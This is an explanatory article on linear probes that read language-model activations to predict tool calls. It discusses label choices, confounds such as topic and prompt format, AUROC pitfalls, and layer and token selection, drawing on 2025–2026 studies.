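# Linear probes for tool-use intention in language models, and how to check that they predict behaviour

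## What a tool-use probe reads and what it can mistake for intention

A tool-use probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state just before the model answers and predicts whether the model will call a tool, such as a web search, a calculator or a function that sends e-mail. "Intention" here means how likely the model is to start a tool call given the prompt, and implies nothing about beliefs, wishes or experience. These probes often score very well, but it is hard to establish what the score reflects, because prompts that lead to tool calls also look different from prompts that do not.

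### How a tool call happens

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. In chat, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat template turns the list of messages (the developer's system instruction, the user's request, earlier replies) into one token sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. For many models, the template also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

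Tools enter the prompt the same way. The developer supplies a name, a description and a list of arguments for each function, and the template writes these into the prompt, usually as JSON, a structured text format. Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the example of a function that returns the current temperature. When the user asks about Paris, the model writes a short block of JSON that names the function and fills in the city and the unit. This only requests the call, and outside code has to execute the function and append the result to the conversation.

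Many models begin a tool call with a special token that has no other use. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode switched off. In that setting, any response that includes a call starts with the call-opening token, so the model chooses between calling and answering in a single next-token prediction. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the call-opening token as a direct measure of the disposition to call. This measurement requires one pass through the model and no generated text. It is imperfect because some calls come midway through an answer, and one of the paper's five models, gpt-oss-20b, has no single opening token.

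In the Qwen3 prompts of Gong and colleagues, the user's request is followed by the marker for the assistant's turn and an empty reasoning block, both identical in every prompt. The last prompt token, where most tool-use studies read the model's activations, is therefore always the same. Any difference between prompts in the activations at that token comes from earlier tokens through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text.

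### From activation to score

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, carries a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written *h* below.

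A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and adds a constant:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until prompts with a positive label tend to get a high *p* and the rest a low one. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it.

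*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out a chain of thought before they act. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a children's song, but the only available tool could only set the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the model replied that it could not play music. When a user asked it to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton and a salon-search function was available, the probe gave a probability of 0.9992, and the model called the function.

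The usual summary of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three prompts that led to a call receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two prompts that did not receive 0.6 and 0.2. The prompt that led to a call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not guarantee that a prompt with *p* = 0.9 leads to a call nine times in ten.

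Before either model had written any reasoning tokens, Esakkiraja and colleagues' best probes achieved an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, but its labels record whether the task needs a tool, not whether the model calls one.

### Why predict the call in advance

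Because outside code runs the tool, an operator could wait for the model's tool request and inspect it, which is enough for some purposes. But calls take time and money, and as Chen and colleagues point out, some, such as sending an e-mail or executing code, can have irreversible effects. When a model skips a call, it can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it could have looked up. A probe reading taken before generation could trigger a confirmation step, or a second look at a user's request that the model is about to answer from memory. With reasoning models, the reading also comes several hundred tokens before the call.

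The same kind of reading can flag a doubtful choice of tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the activations from a few example requests for each tool, then compare each new request's activations with these averages. Calls are more often wrong when a request is about equally close to the averages for two tools, and this signal predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models. Such a warning would be useful before a model sends a message, makes a booking or issues a refund, where an error is difficult to undo.

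All of these uses require the probe to still work on prompts unlike those in its training data, and it is on those prompts that how we interpret it begins to matter.

### The benchmarks

Four collections of tasks recur in this research:

- When2Call, which Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, introduced, tests whether a model should call a tool, ask for missing information or admit that it cannot answer. A direct answer is the fourth option and is never correct in the test set, because every question requires a tool.
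- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, mainly checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Its Irrelevance category offers only tools that do not fit the request.
- MetaTool asks a model to choose among similar tools, ten at a time in the version that Wu and colleagues use.
- tau-bench places the model in multi-turn customer-service conversations, for example with an airline or a shop. Its successor, tau²-bench, adds a telecom setting, where the prompts of Gong and colleagues run from about 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and list 16 to 43 tools.

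Ross and colleagues note that the irrelevant tools in BFCL are often on a very different subject from the request. A probe could do well there by detecting the difference in subject, such as a cooking question paired with a currency conversion tool. When2Call keeps the mismatched tool in the same subject area as the question, so that shortcut is less useful.

### Rival explanations for a high score

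A prompt assembled from Chen and colleagues' materials includes the system instruction that the model is "encouraged to use the search tool to check facts before answering", and lists web search, a calculator and Python as tools. The user asks which country the Valea Seacă River, whose Wikipedia page has almost no readers, is in. Suppose a probe gives a search call a probability of 0.97, and the model then makes the call.

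The probe's builder hopes that the activation contains a quantity that sets the odds of the call-opening token, and that the probe has found it. There are at least four other explanations.

A probe may detect the topic of a request rather than the model's intention to call a tool. In most datasets, questions about obscure rivers or tomorrow's weather go with tool calls, and requests for a poem do not. Wu and colleagues note that the activations they study could reveal the required tool because the model is preparing to call it, or only because of what the request is about. On BFCL, a sentence encoder (a separate model that turns text into a vector) identified the required tool from the request alone about as well as the activations did. Their test concerns which tool a request needs, but the same problem could affect a probe for whether the model calls one. Topic can be a poor predictor of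 behaviour. Under a neutral instruction, Qwen3-4B searched on almost none of Chen and colleagues' obscure factual questions, though it answered only 29% of them correctly. A probe that had learned to associate obscure facts with searching would predict calls that this model does not make.

A probe may also detect the instruction to use a tool instead of the intention to use it. Chen and colleagues have both a system prompt that encourages tool use and a neutral one that only permits it. If a training set mixes the two and the model searches mostly under the encouraging one, a probe that detects only the phrase "use the search tool" will separate the examples well. It will fail when the model ignores the instruction, and it can't separate examples whose prompts all contain the same instruction.

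Then there is the tool list. Gong and colleagues crossed two request verbs with two tools on Qwen3-8B, with 100 requests in each combination, and measured how often the model opened a call:

| Request verb | File-writing tool | Review-submission tool |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

For requests that begin with "Review", a probe that merely recognised which tool was on offer would predict the calls almost perfectly.

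Finally, the whole prompt may resemble function-calling training data. Ross and colleagues report that most public datasets of this kind contain many examples in which the prompt lists tools and the model calls one, and far fewer in which it refrains. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught the model to associate the format of such prompts with calling. Gong and colleagues found that when the system prompt contained only the formatting instructions for a call, Qwen3-8B's mean probability of opening one was close to 1 on coding tasks, even when the request only asked for a discussion of the code. With role instructions and tool descriptions but no formatting instructions, the probability fell below one in a million. If the non-call examples in a probe's training set are ordinary chats, the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt's format rather than an intention to call a tool.

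Some of these rivals, such as the formatting instructions and the tool list, do affect whether the model calls a tool, so a probe that detects them is detecting a cause. Such a probe is still a poor stand-in for the disposition, because other parts of the prompt counteract these influences. Gong and colleagues found that, with the full system prompt, the mean call probability was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests with an analysis verb such as "discuss" or "explore". The format is the same in both cases, so a probe that had learned only the format would give both the same score.

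### Everything a probe reads comes from the prompt

Before generation, a probe's score depends only on the prompt. The model's weights are fixed, and chance enters only when the model samples its first output token. For a prompt *x*, the activation at layer *l* is therefore a fixed function of the text, *h* = *f_l*(*x*), and so is the probe's score, *w*·*f_l*(*x*) + *b*. This means we cannot show that the probe detects intention by showing that it has found something that is not in the text.

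By the data-processing inequality, computation on a text cannot add information about a label: *I*(*T*; *f_l*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *x*). Here *T* is the label, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, an earlier language model, and concluded that its internal vectors hold no more information about grammar than the sentence itself. The paper also questioned whether probing makes sense as a scientific endeavour.

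A linear probe can be informative even if the prompt already contains all the information it reads, because processing can make that information easier to extract. Mutual information does not measure ease of extraction, which is closer to what a linear probe tests. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that takes limited data into account, and under that measure the data processing inequality no longer holds. The text of a prompt may determine how likely a model is to call a tool, but predicting this from the raw words could take something as complex as the model itself. If a weighted sum of the activations at some layer is enough to predict it, the earlier layers have already done much of the necessary computation.

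Surface cues are also easy to extract, often at the very first layers. Gong and colleagues built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept only the pairs in which changing the verb switched the model between calling a tool and answering directly, so the verb perfectly predicts the call in these data. A linear probe at the last prompt token separates the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 1. Yet the difference along the direction that later controls the call stays near zero through the first fifteen layers and rises sharply only in layers 20 to 23. At layer 24, copying the activation from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner makes the model open a call every time. The early probe therefore detects the wording of the request well before the state that controls the call has formed. "Review" was one of the analysis verbs in these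 pairs, and a probe that had learned only the verb would give it the same low score with either tool in the table above, even though the model's call rate rose from 4% with one to 100% with the other.

A probe can read a property that plays no part in what the model does next. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance from networks trained on synthetic data, even when that property was distributed as random noise. The networks had encoded it incidentally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), drawing in part on Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), makes the same point about current language models, whose activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

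How much of a probe's accuracy can be explained by cues in the text depends heavily on the label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell before or after the model's training cutoff. Features of the text alone reached 94.0 to 95.2%, largely because the question mentions a year. When the label was whether the model refused or made up an answer, which depends on the model's own behaviour, the probe beat a predictor based on word frequencies by 7.4 percentage points. A tool-call probe could resemble either case, and its AUROC alone is not enough to determine which.

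The remaining question is whether the probe reads the quantity that determines this model's choice or a feature that only accompanies the choice in the data. The question is specific to each model, because models respond differently to the same requests. With the same tools and neutral system instruction, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of Chen and colleagues' questions, while a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters called one on 83% of them. Question topics and tool descriptions alone therefore cannot explain the gap.

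## Choosing the label: tool called, tool needed or tool requested

A probe learns to predict the label attached to its training prompts, so the label determines what a high score can mean. Studies of tool use have three kinds of label but often describe the resulting probes in similar terms. A call label records whether the model called a tool, which requires running the model with the tools available and checking its output. A need label records whether the model fails the task without a tool, which requires a separate run with the tools removed. The dataset's creators assign a request label by deciding from the text which action or tool a request calls for, without having to run a model.

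The labels can disagree on a single request, as in these constructed cases:

| Case | Call label | Need label | Request label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can reliably work out 21 + 59 but opens the calculator anyway | Call | Not needed | Direct answer |
| A small model answers 867 × 671 directly and gets it wrong | No call | Needed | Calculator |
| The user asks for a student's grades, the only tool looks up contact details, and the model calls it | Call | Needed | Unable to answer |
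| A large model correctly recalls an obscure date | No call | Not needed | Search |

A probe for tool-use intention is meant to predict whether the model will call a tool, and only the "tool called" label records this. A probe can match the "tool needed" or "tool requested" label perfectly and still be wrong about what the model will do.

### Labels from the request alone

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can score highly on labels that don't record what the model does. They label requests by three properties: whether the answer depends on outside information, whether the task involves processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something in an external system, as a booking does. The labels follow the wording closely. "Find a hotel" counts as read-only even if the user plans to book one, because the only verb is "find".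 A request would get the same labels whether the model being probed always calls a tool or never does. For four open-weight models, linear probes trained on 1,600 requests got all three properties right for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 test requests.

When2Call also uses request labels, and models' behaviour can differ greatly from them. To find a model's choice, Ross and colleagues compare the probabilities it assigns to four prepared responses, one of which is a tool call. On questions with no tools available, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the tool call 67% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 21% of the time. A probe that reproduced the labels would predict no call on any of these questions, and for the Llama model it would be wrong on about two-thirds of them.

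A request label can be read from a model's activations even when the model struggles to make the call. Wu and colleagues could identify the requested tool from activations in the Gemma and Llama base models they tested, although the models were poor at generating it.

### Labels from failure without a tool

Need labels depend on the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces one set of such labels in its benchmark, When2Tool (separate from When2Call). The benchmark has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks, such as arithmetic with a calculator, fact lookup with a document search, or predicting a program's output with a code runner. Fifteen have single-step tasks, and the other three have tasks with three dependent steps. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The hard ones include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about fictional places,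 which no model could have learned about in training.

To get the need label, the researchers make the model answer without tools and label the tool as needed if the model fails. The main probe is a logistic regression on the activations of all layers at the last prompt token, joined into one vector. It uses only the 15 single-step environments, with 900 training tasks and 2,250 test tasks. AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, with four other models in between. Within a single difficulty level it ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, so the probe does more than tell easy tasks from hard ones.

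These numbers measure how well the activations predict failure without a tool. The same models' calls follow a different pattern. Under a default prompt with no special instruction about tool use, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the 750 easy test tasks. It solves only 37% of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools, so many of those calls may have been needed. Llama-3.3-70B is a clearer case of overcalling, because it solves about 75% of them without tools but made 1,482 calls on the same 750 tasks.

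If a model calls a tool on every prompt or on none, its call label is constant and there is nothing for a call probe to learn, but a need probe can still score well. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed both extremes in *To Call or Not to Call*, where they gave seven models a search tool and asked them to describe entities taken from real chat logs. Llama3.2-3B searched every time and Mistral3.1-24B never did. Searching would have improved the answer in 57% of cases for Llama and 51% for Mistral. Anyone building a call probe therefore has to check first that the model sometimes calls and sometimes does not.

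The same study shows that needing a tool is different from benefiting from one. A search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's unaided answers that fell short on factual accuracy and worsened 32% of those that were already accurate. Llama3.2-3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, and scored 2%. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of the problems, it scored 14%. Small neural networks trained on the models' final-layer activations predicted need better than they predicted benefit, which also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

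### Using a need probe to control calls

When2Tool uses its probe to correct the model's behaviour. Depending on the probe's output, it starts the model's response with either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that a tool is needed, then lets the model continue. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this cut the average number of calls per task from 0.94 to 0.58 and lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 88.5%. The added sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

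In an appendix, the researchers replace the probe with three other signals on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, keeping everything else the same. The first is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it can answer without tools. The second, "self-ask", is the probability of "No" when they ask the model whether it can solve the task without tools. The third is the probability that the first output token opens a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with self-ask and 85.6% with the call-opening token. No setting for stated confidence gave a call rate near 0.76, but at about half a call per task it also did worse than the probe. The probe stopped outperforming the alternatives only at the lowest call rates, where it also made fewer calls than they did.

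The probability of the call-opening token can still be a good measure of intention despite its weak result, because it reflects what the model is about to do. This controller is meant to override that when it is a mistake, so it has to detect when a tool is needed, which can differ from when the model is inclined to call one.

In another appendix, the researchers tested whether the need labels add anything to the benchmark's own difficulty levels. They trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, leaving out the medium tasks, and used it to control calls in the same way. At one threshold the need probe reached 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, against 82.2% with 0.469 calls for the difficulty probe. At other thresholds the two probes made different numbers of calls, and neither was consistently better. The difficulty probe also had only 600 training examples, against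 900 for the need probe. The researchers conclude that model-specific labels are useful, but acknowledge that the need probe may still rely on surface cues to difficulty. Their tests on held-out environments are also relevant, but they concern whether a tool is needed rather than whether the model calls one.

### How often need and behaviour disagree

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave every prompt both a need label and a call label. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models could use a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark.

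For the need label, each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a single wrong answer counted as needing the tool. For the call label, the model ran with the tool available and always took its most probable next token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Need and behaviour disagreed on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions, depending on the model. The errors also ran in different directions, as the arithmetic counts for two of the models show:

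| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and called | 438 | 526 |
| Needed but not called | 140 | 1,559 |
| Not needed but called | 1,526 | 600 |
| Not needed and not called | 1,896 | 1,315 |

We can calculate from these counts how well a perfect need probe would predict calls. If its score always matched the correct need label, its AUROC for calls would be 0.58 on Qwen3-8B and 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B, where it would do slightly worse than guessing. Across all four models and both datasets, this AUROC ranges from 0.46 to 0.61. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting need could therefore be almost useless for predicting whether the model calls a tool.

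Some of the disagreement depends on how strict the need label is. A model that answers a problem correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. However, strictness can't explain Qwen3-8B's 1,526 unneeded calls, because the model made them on problems it had solved in all ten attempts.

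Asking a model whether it needs a tool is no substitute for observing whether it calls one. When Qwen3-8B first had to state whether a tool was necessary, its decision about calling one changed on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

### Two probes and the angle between them

Cheng and colleagues then trained one linear probe on the need labels and another on the call labels, at every layer and at each of the last 20 prompt tokens. They used the same form, loss function and optimiser for both, and scored them on a held-out 30% of the data with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The call probe reached 0.4 or more over broad regions of nearly every model. The need probe did so for most models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The researchers' explanation is that an arithmetic expression shows how hard the problem is, whereas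 the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether the model knows the answer.

To compare the two directions, the researchers computed their cosine similarity:

cos(*w*_need, *w*_call) = *w*_need·*w*_call / (‖*w*_need‖ ‖*w*_call‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. For the Qwen models on arithmetic, it was fairly high at some intermediate layers and tokens but fell close to zero in the late layers at the last prompt token, which determine the first output token. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, the final-layer values were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

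Orthogonality means that moving an activation along the need direction leaves the call probe's score unchanged. For any step size α,

*w*_call·(*h* + α*w*_need) = *w*_call·*h* + α(*w*_call·*w*_need) = *w*_call·*h*

The two scores can still have a large covariance across prompts when the weight vectors are orthogonal, because that covariance is *w*_needᵀΣ*w*_call, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Unrelated directions would also give a cosine near zero, since random directions in the 70B model's 8,192-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about ±0.01. The need and call labels agree so poorly in these data that there was little reason to expect probes trained on them to align. The orthogonality may therefore largely restate the mismatch between need and calls in geometric terms, although the paper presents it as the explanation.

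The word "knowing" in the paper's title presents a similar difficulty. In most of the mismatches, the final-layer need probe gave the correct need label, but the model acted against it. The authors conclude that the model recognises its need for a tool but fails to act on it. However, a probe that had only learned to detect long arithmetic expressions could produce the same pattern, even if the model did not use that information to judge its own ability.

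The need probe is still useful for control. When the researchers used it to force or block the call-opening token, the mismatch on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. Such a large improvement also shows that the probe predicts the model's own calls poorly, because following it would have changed little if it predicted them well.

### Graded call labels

The call rate *r* is the share of runs in which the model calls a tool when the prompt and sampling settings stay the same. It measures disposition better than a yes-or-no call label, which is the same whether the model calls a tool almost every time or only slightly more than half the time.

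Suppose a model calls the tool in a fraction *r* = 0.6 of its sampled responses to a prompt. A single response then gives the label "no call" 40% of the time, and two independent responses disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Estimating *r* from ten responses gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, and there is about a 17% chance that fewer than half of them contain a call. With 100 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

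This noise also limits a probe's score. Suppose half the prompts have a call rate of 0.6 and half a rate of 0.4, and a probe ranks every prompt in the first group above every prompt in the second. Measured against one sampled response per prompt, this ideal probe has an AUROC of only 0.60. If the rates were 0.99 and 0.01, its AUROC would be 0.99. A low score can therefore mean that the probe is poor or that the model's tool use varies between samples of the same prompt, and repeated sampling helps distinguish the two.

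Agents vary from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1.0, a common default for the setting that controls randomness in token choice. The models produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task on average. This counts any change in the sequence, so it does not directly measure how often a model switches between calling a tool and not calling one. However, 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps.

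Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but the label is still yes or no, so it doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that chooses between a call and one alternative, and calls the tool 60% of the time at temperature 1.0, will call it about 64% of the time at temperature 0.7 and every time under greedy decoding. A call label is therefore incomplete without the decoding settings that produced it.

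The log-probability of the call-opening token, where a model has one, is a graded label without sampling noise. Cheng and colleagues use a closely related quantity that compares the opening token with its strongest competitor:

*P*(call) = *p*(opening token) / (*p*(opening token) + *p*(most probable other token))

This value exceeds 0.5 exactly when greedy decoding would open a call. It differs from the call rate under sampling. If the opening token has probability 0.3, its strongest competitor has 0.2 and many other tokens share the rest, the formula gives 0.6, but at temperature 1.0 the model opens its response with a call only 30% of the time.

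A graded label also records differences that a yes-or-no label omits. In the paired coding prompts of Gong and colleagues, the opening token's average logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) was 32.3 for verbs such as "write" and 25.1 for verbs such as "discuss". If a competing token's logit stays the same, this gap multiplies the odds of a call against that token by about 1,300. A prompt halfway between these two might get the same yes-or-no label as one of them, even though a much smaller change would reverse the model's choice.

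Probes can be fitted to graded labels with little change. Logistic loss works with a call rate *r* in place of a 0 or 1, as −*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probe's predicted probability of a call. Linear regression can predict the log-probability of the token that opens a tool call. Reasoning models usually begin their output with a chain of thought, so the first token's probabilities say little about a later call, and repeated sampling is safer. When a tool call would start at the first output token, the log-probability of its opening token is also a baseline that any probe should outperform.

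### Errors in a finished call

Other probes are trained to detect mistakes in a call the model has just written. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 750 BFCL requests each and read the activations at the last token of the finished call. They labelled each call as correct or incorrect. The errors include arguments with the right type but the wrong value, such as a valid but incorrect city name, which a format check would miss.

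For models that made correct calls more than 80% of the time, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. A baseline that used only the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens averaged 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models of 70 billion. The probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. False alarms would be a problem in practice, because at a threshold that catches 90% of the errors, probes on the smaller models also flagged 50 to 60% of the correct calls.

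An error probe cannot predict whether a model will call a tool, because it reads the activations only after the model has made that choice. Labels for tool calls and for correct calls can also disagree, because a model that is almost certain to call a tool may still fill in the wrong city. Unnecessary calls count as errors in this study, but they made up less than 4% of any model's outputs, so the probes had few examples from which to learn when a model should not have called a tool.

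## Fitting the probe: token position, layer and direction

Once every prompt has a call label, fitting a probe takes seconds. What the probe measures depends mostly on the choices around the fit: the token, the layer, the penalty on the weights, and whether the direction comes from the classifier or from the class averages. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt with the tools available and save its output.
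2. Record the activation at one fixed token, usually the last prompt token, at each candidate layer.
3. Label each prompt 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it did not.
4. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets.
5. Standardise each coordinate: subtract its training mean *m_j* and divide by its training standard deviation *s_j*.
6. Fit a regularised logistic regression for each layer and for several penalty strengths.
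7. Keep the layer and penalty with the best validation score, and score that one probe once on the test set.

Recording the activations costs almost nothing, because the model has to process the prompt before it can write. The logistic regression in step 6 minimises

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where *y* is the call label, *p* the predicted probability of a call, and *N* the number of training prompts. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

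The penalty matters because activations have so many coordinates. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 per layer, while Cheng and colleagues trained on only about 570 questions, 70% of TruthfulQA. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights then grow for as long as the optimiser runs. Yeats and colleagues used such a penalty for their error probes. Cheng and colleagues did not include one in their loss, although stopping the optimiser early can have a similar effect.

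Standardising puts the coordinates on the same scale, so the penalty applies to them equally. Otherwise the penalty would have little effect on a coordinate with large values, because a small weight on it is enough to change the score. The fitted weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, so we divide each weight by *s_j* to recover a direction in the original activation space.

### Which token to read

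If a model opens a tool call with its first output token, the last prompt token is the natural place to probe, because the model predicts its first output from the activation there. Earlier tokens may hold only part of the information. Gong and colleagues copied activations between their paired coding prompts and found that the effect on the call moves from the verb's token in earlier layers to the last prompt token in later ones.

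Reading activations at too late a token is a worse mistake. A probe at the call-opening token would score perfectly and be useless, because that token appears only when the model calls a tool. An off-by-one error in the recording code can cause this. Models such as Qwen3 allow a simple check because they do not add position information to their token embeddings. If every prompt ends with the same token, that token's embedding is the same vector in every prompt, so a probe fitted before the first layer must have a test AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any other value means the code is reading the wrong token.

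A reasoning model's text gradually reveals whether it will call a tool. When a user asked Qwen3-4B about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model ended its reasoning by stating that it would call the weather function for that location. A probe at the end of such a passage can predict the call from the stated plan, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model was disposed to do before stating that plan.

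Esakkiraja and colleagues measured how well probes predict a tool call at different points in the reasoning. They ran Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call and BFCL and labelled each response by whether the model called a tool. They then ran each prompt and response through the model again to collect activations. These match the activations from when the model was writing, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. They trained a separate logistic probe at each of nine token positions in roughly every fourth layer. The positions ran from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, so each example was scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it.

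The best layer's AUROC was already above 0.90 before any reasoning. It dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then recovered and came close to 1 by the end. The paper suggests that the reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks its first inclination.

Part of the dip may have a simpler cause. The last prompt token is the same for every example, but the token 5% of the way through the reasoning can be almost any word, and much of the activation there helps predict the next word. In the groups of When2Call examples for which the paper gives lengths, Qwen3-4B's reasoning averaged about 160 to 540 tokens, so the 5% mark comes about 8 to 27 tokens in, when the model is often still restating the request. Reading the activation at the end of the first sentence instead would keep the token nearly the same across examples and show how much of the dip remains.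 This would also work in live use, where a percentage position can't be located until the reasoning ends.

The early probe's yes-or-no prediction matched that of the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The final probe was almost always right, so the early probe must have been right on roughly 80% of prompts or more. Some agreement is expected by chance, and the amount depends on how often the model calls a tool. In the When2Call test set, a tool call is the correct action in 57% of examples. Two unrelated predictors that each predicted a call at that rate would agree 51% of the time. If each predicted a call on 80% of prompts, they would agree 68% of the time.

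Where the early and final predictions differ, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong. Repeated sampling would help distinguish these cases, because if the model calls a tool in only half the samples, there was no settled decision for the early probe to detect. Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, which showed the same dip and recovery but lower early agreement.

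### Which layer to read

In the heatmaps of Esakkiraja and colleagues, the strongest probes are in the middle to late layers. Cheng and colleagues likewise found the call easiest to predict in late layers and near the end of the prompt. It is tempting to conclude that the best-scoring layer is where the model makes its choice, but measurements by Gong and colleagues on seven models show why this does not follow:

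| Model | Number of layers | First layer with probe AUROC above 0.9 | Layer used to control the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1 | 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0 | 31 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 40 | 1 | 35 |

Layers are numbered from 0. In all seven models, probes on early layers can score highly just by detecting the request verb. If dozens of layers have nearly the same AUROC, which one scores highest on the validation set is more or less chance. Validation AUROC is a sound way to choose a layer for prediction, but finding the layer that controls the tool call requires an intervention.

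The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses all layers at once, so no layer has to be chosen, but its input is much longer. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 2,560 coordinates each, the input has about 92,000 coordinates. There are only 900 training tasks, so the result depends heavily on the regularization penalty. Such a probe also gives no single direction at one layer that an experimenter could test.

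### Choosing the layer without inflating the score

Nine positions and about ten layers give 90 possible probes. If we score all of them on the same test folds and report the best, the result is too high on average, because the winner is partly the probe that was luckiest on those folds. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* includes a short proof for prediction losses, and the same argument applies to AUROC. If *m_i* is the measured AUROC of probe *i* and μ_*i* its true value, then

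E[max(*m*_1, …, *m_k*)] ≥ max(μ_1, …, μ_*k*)

even when each *m_i* is unbiased on its own.

Suppose the activations contain no information about calls, and the data consist of 100 prompts that led to a call and 100 that did not. A single probe's test AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 90 independent probes would average about 0.60, which could be mistaken for a weak signal. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

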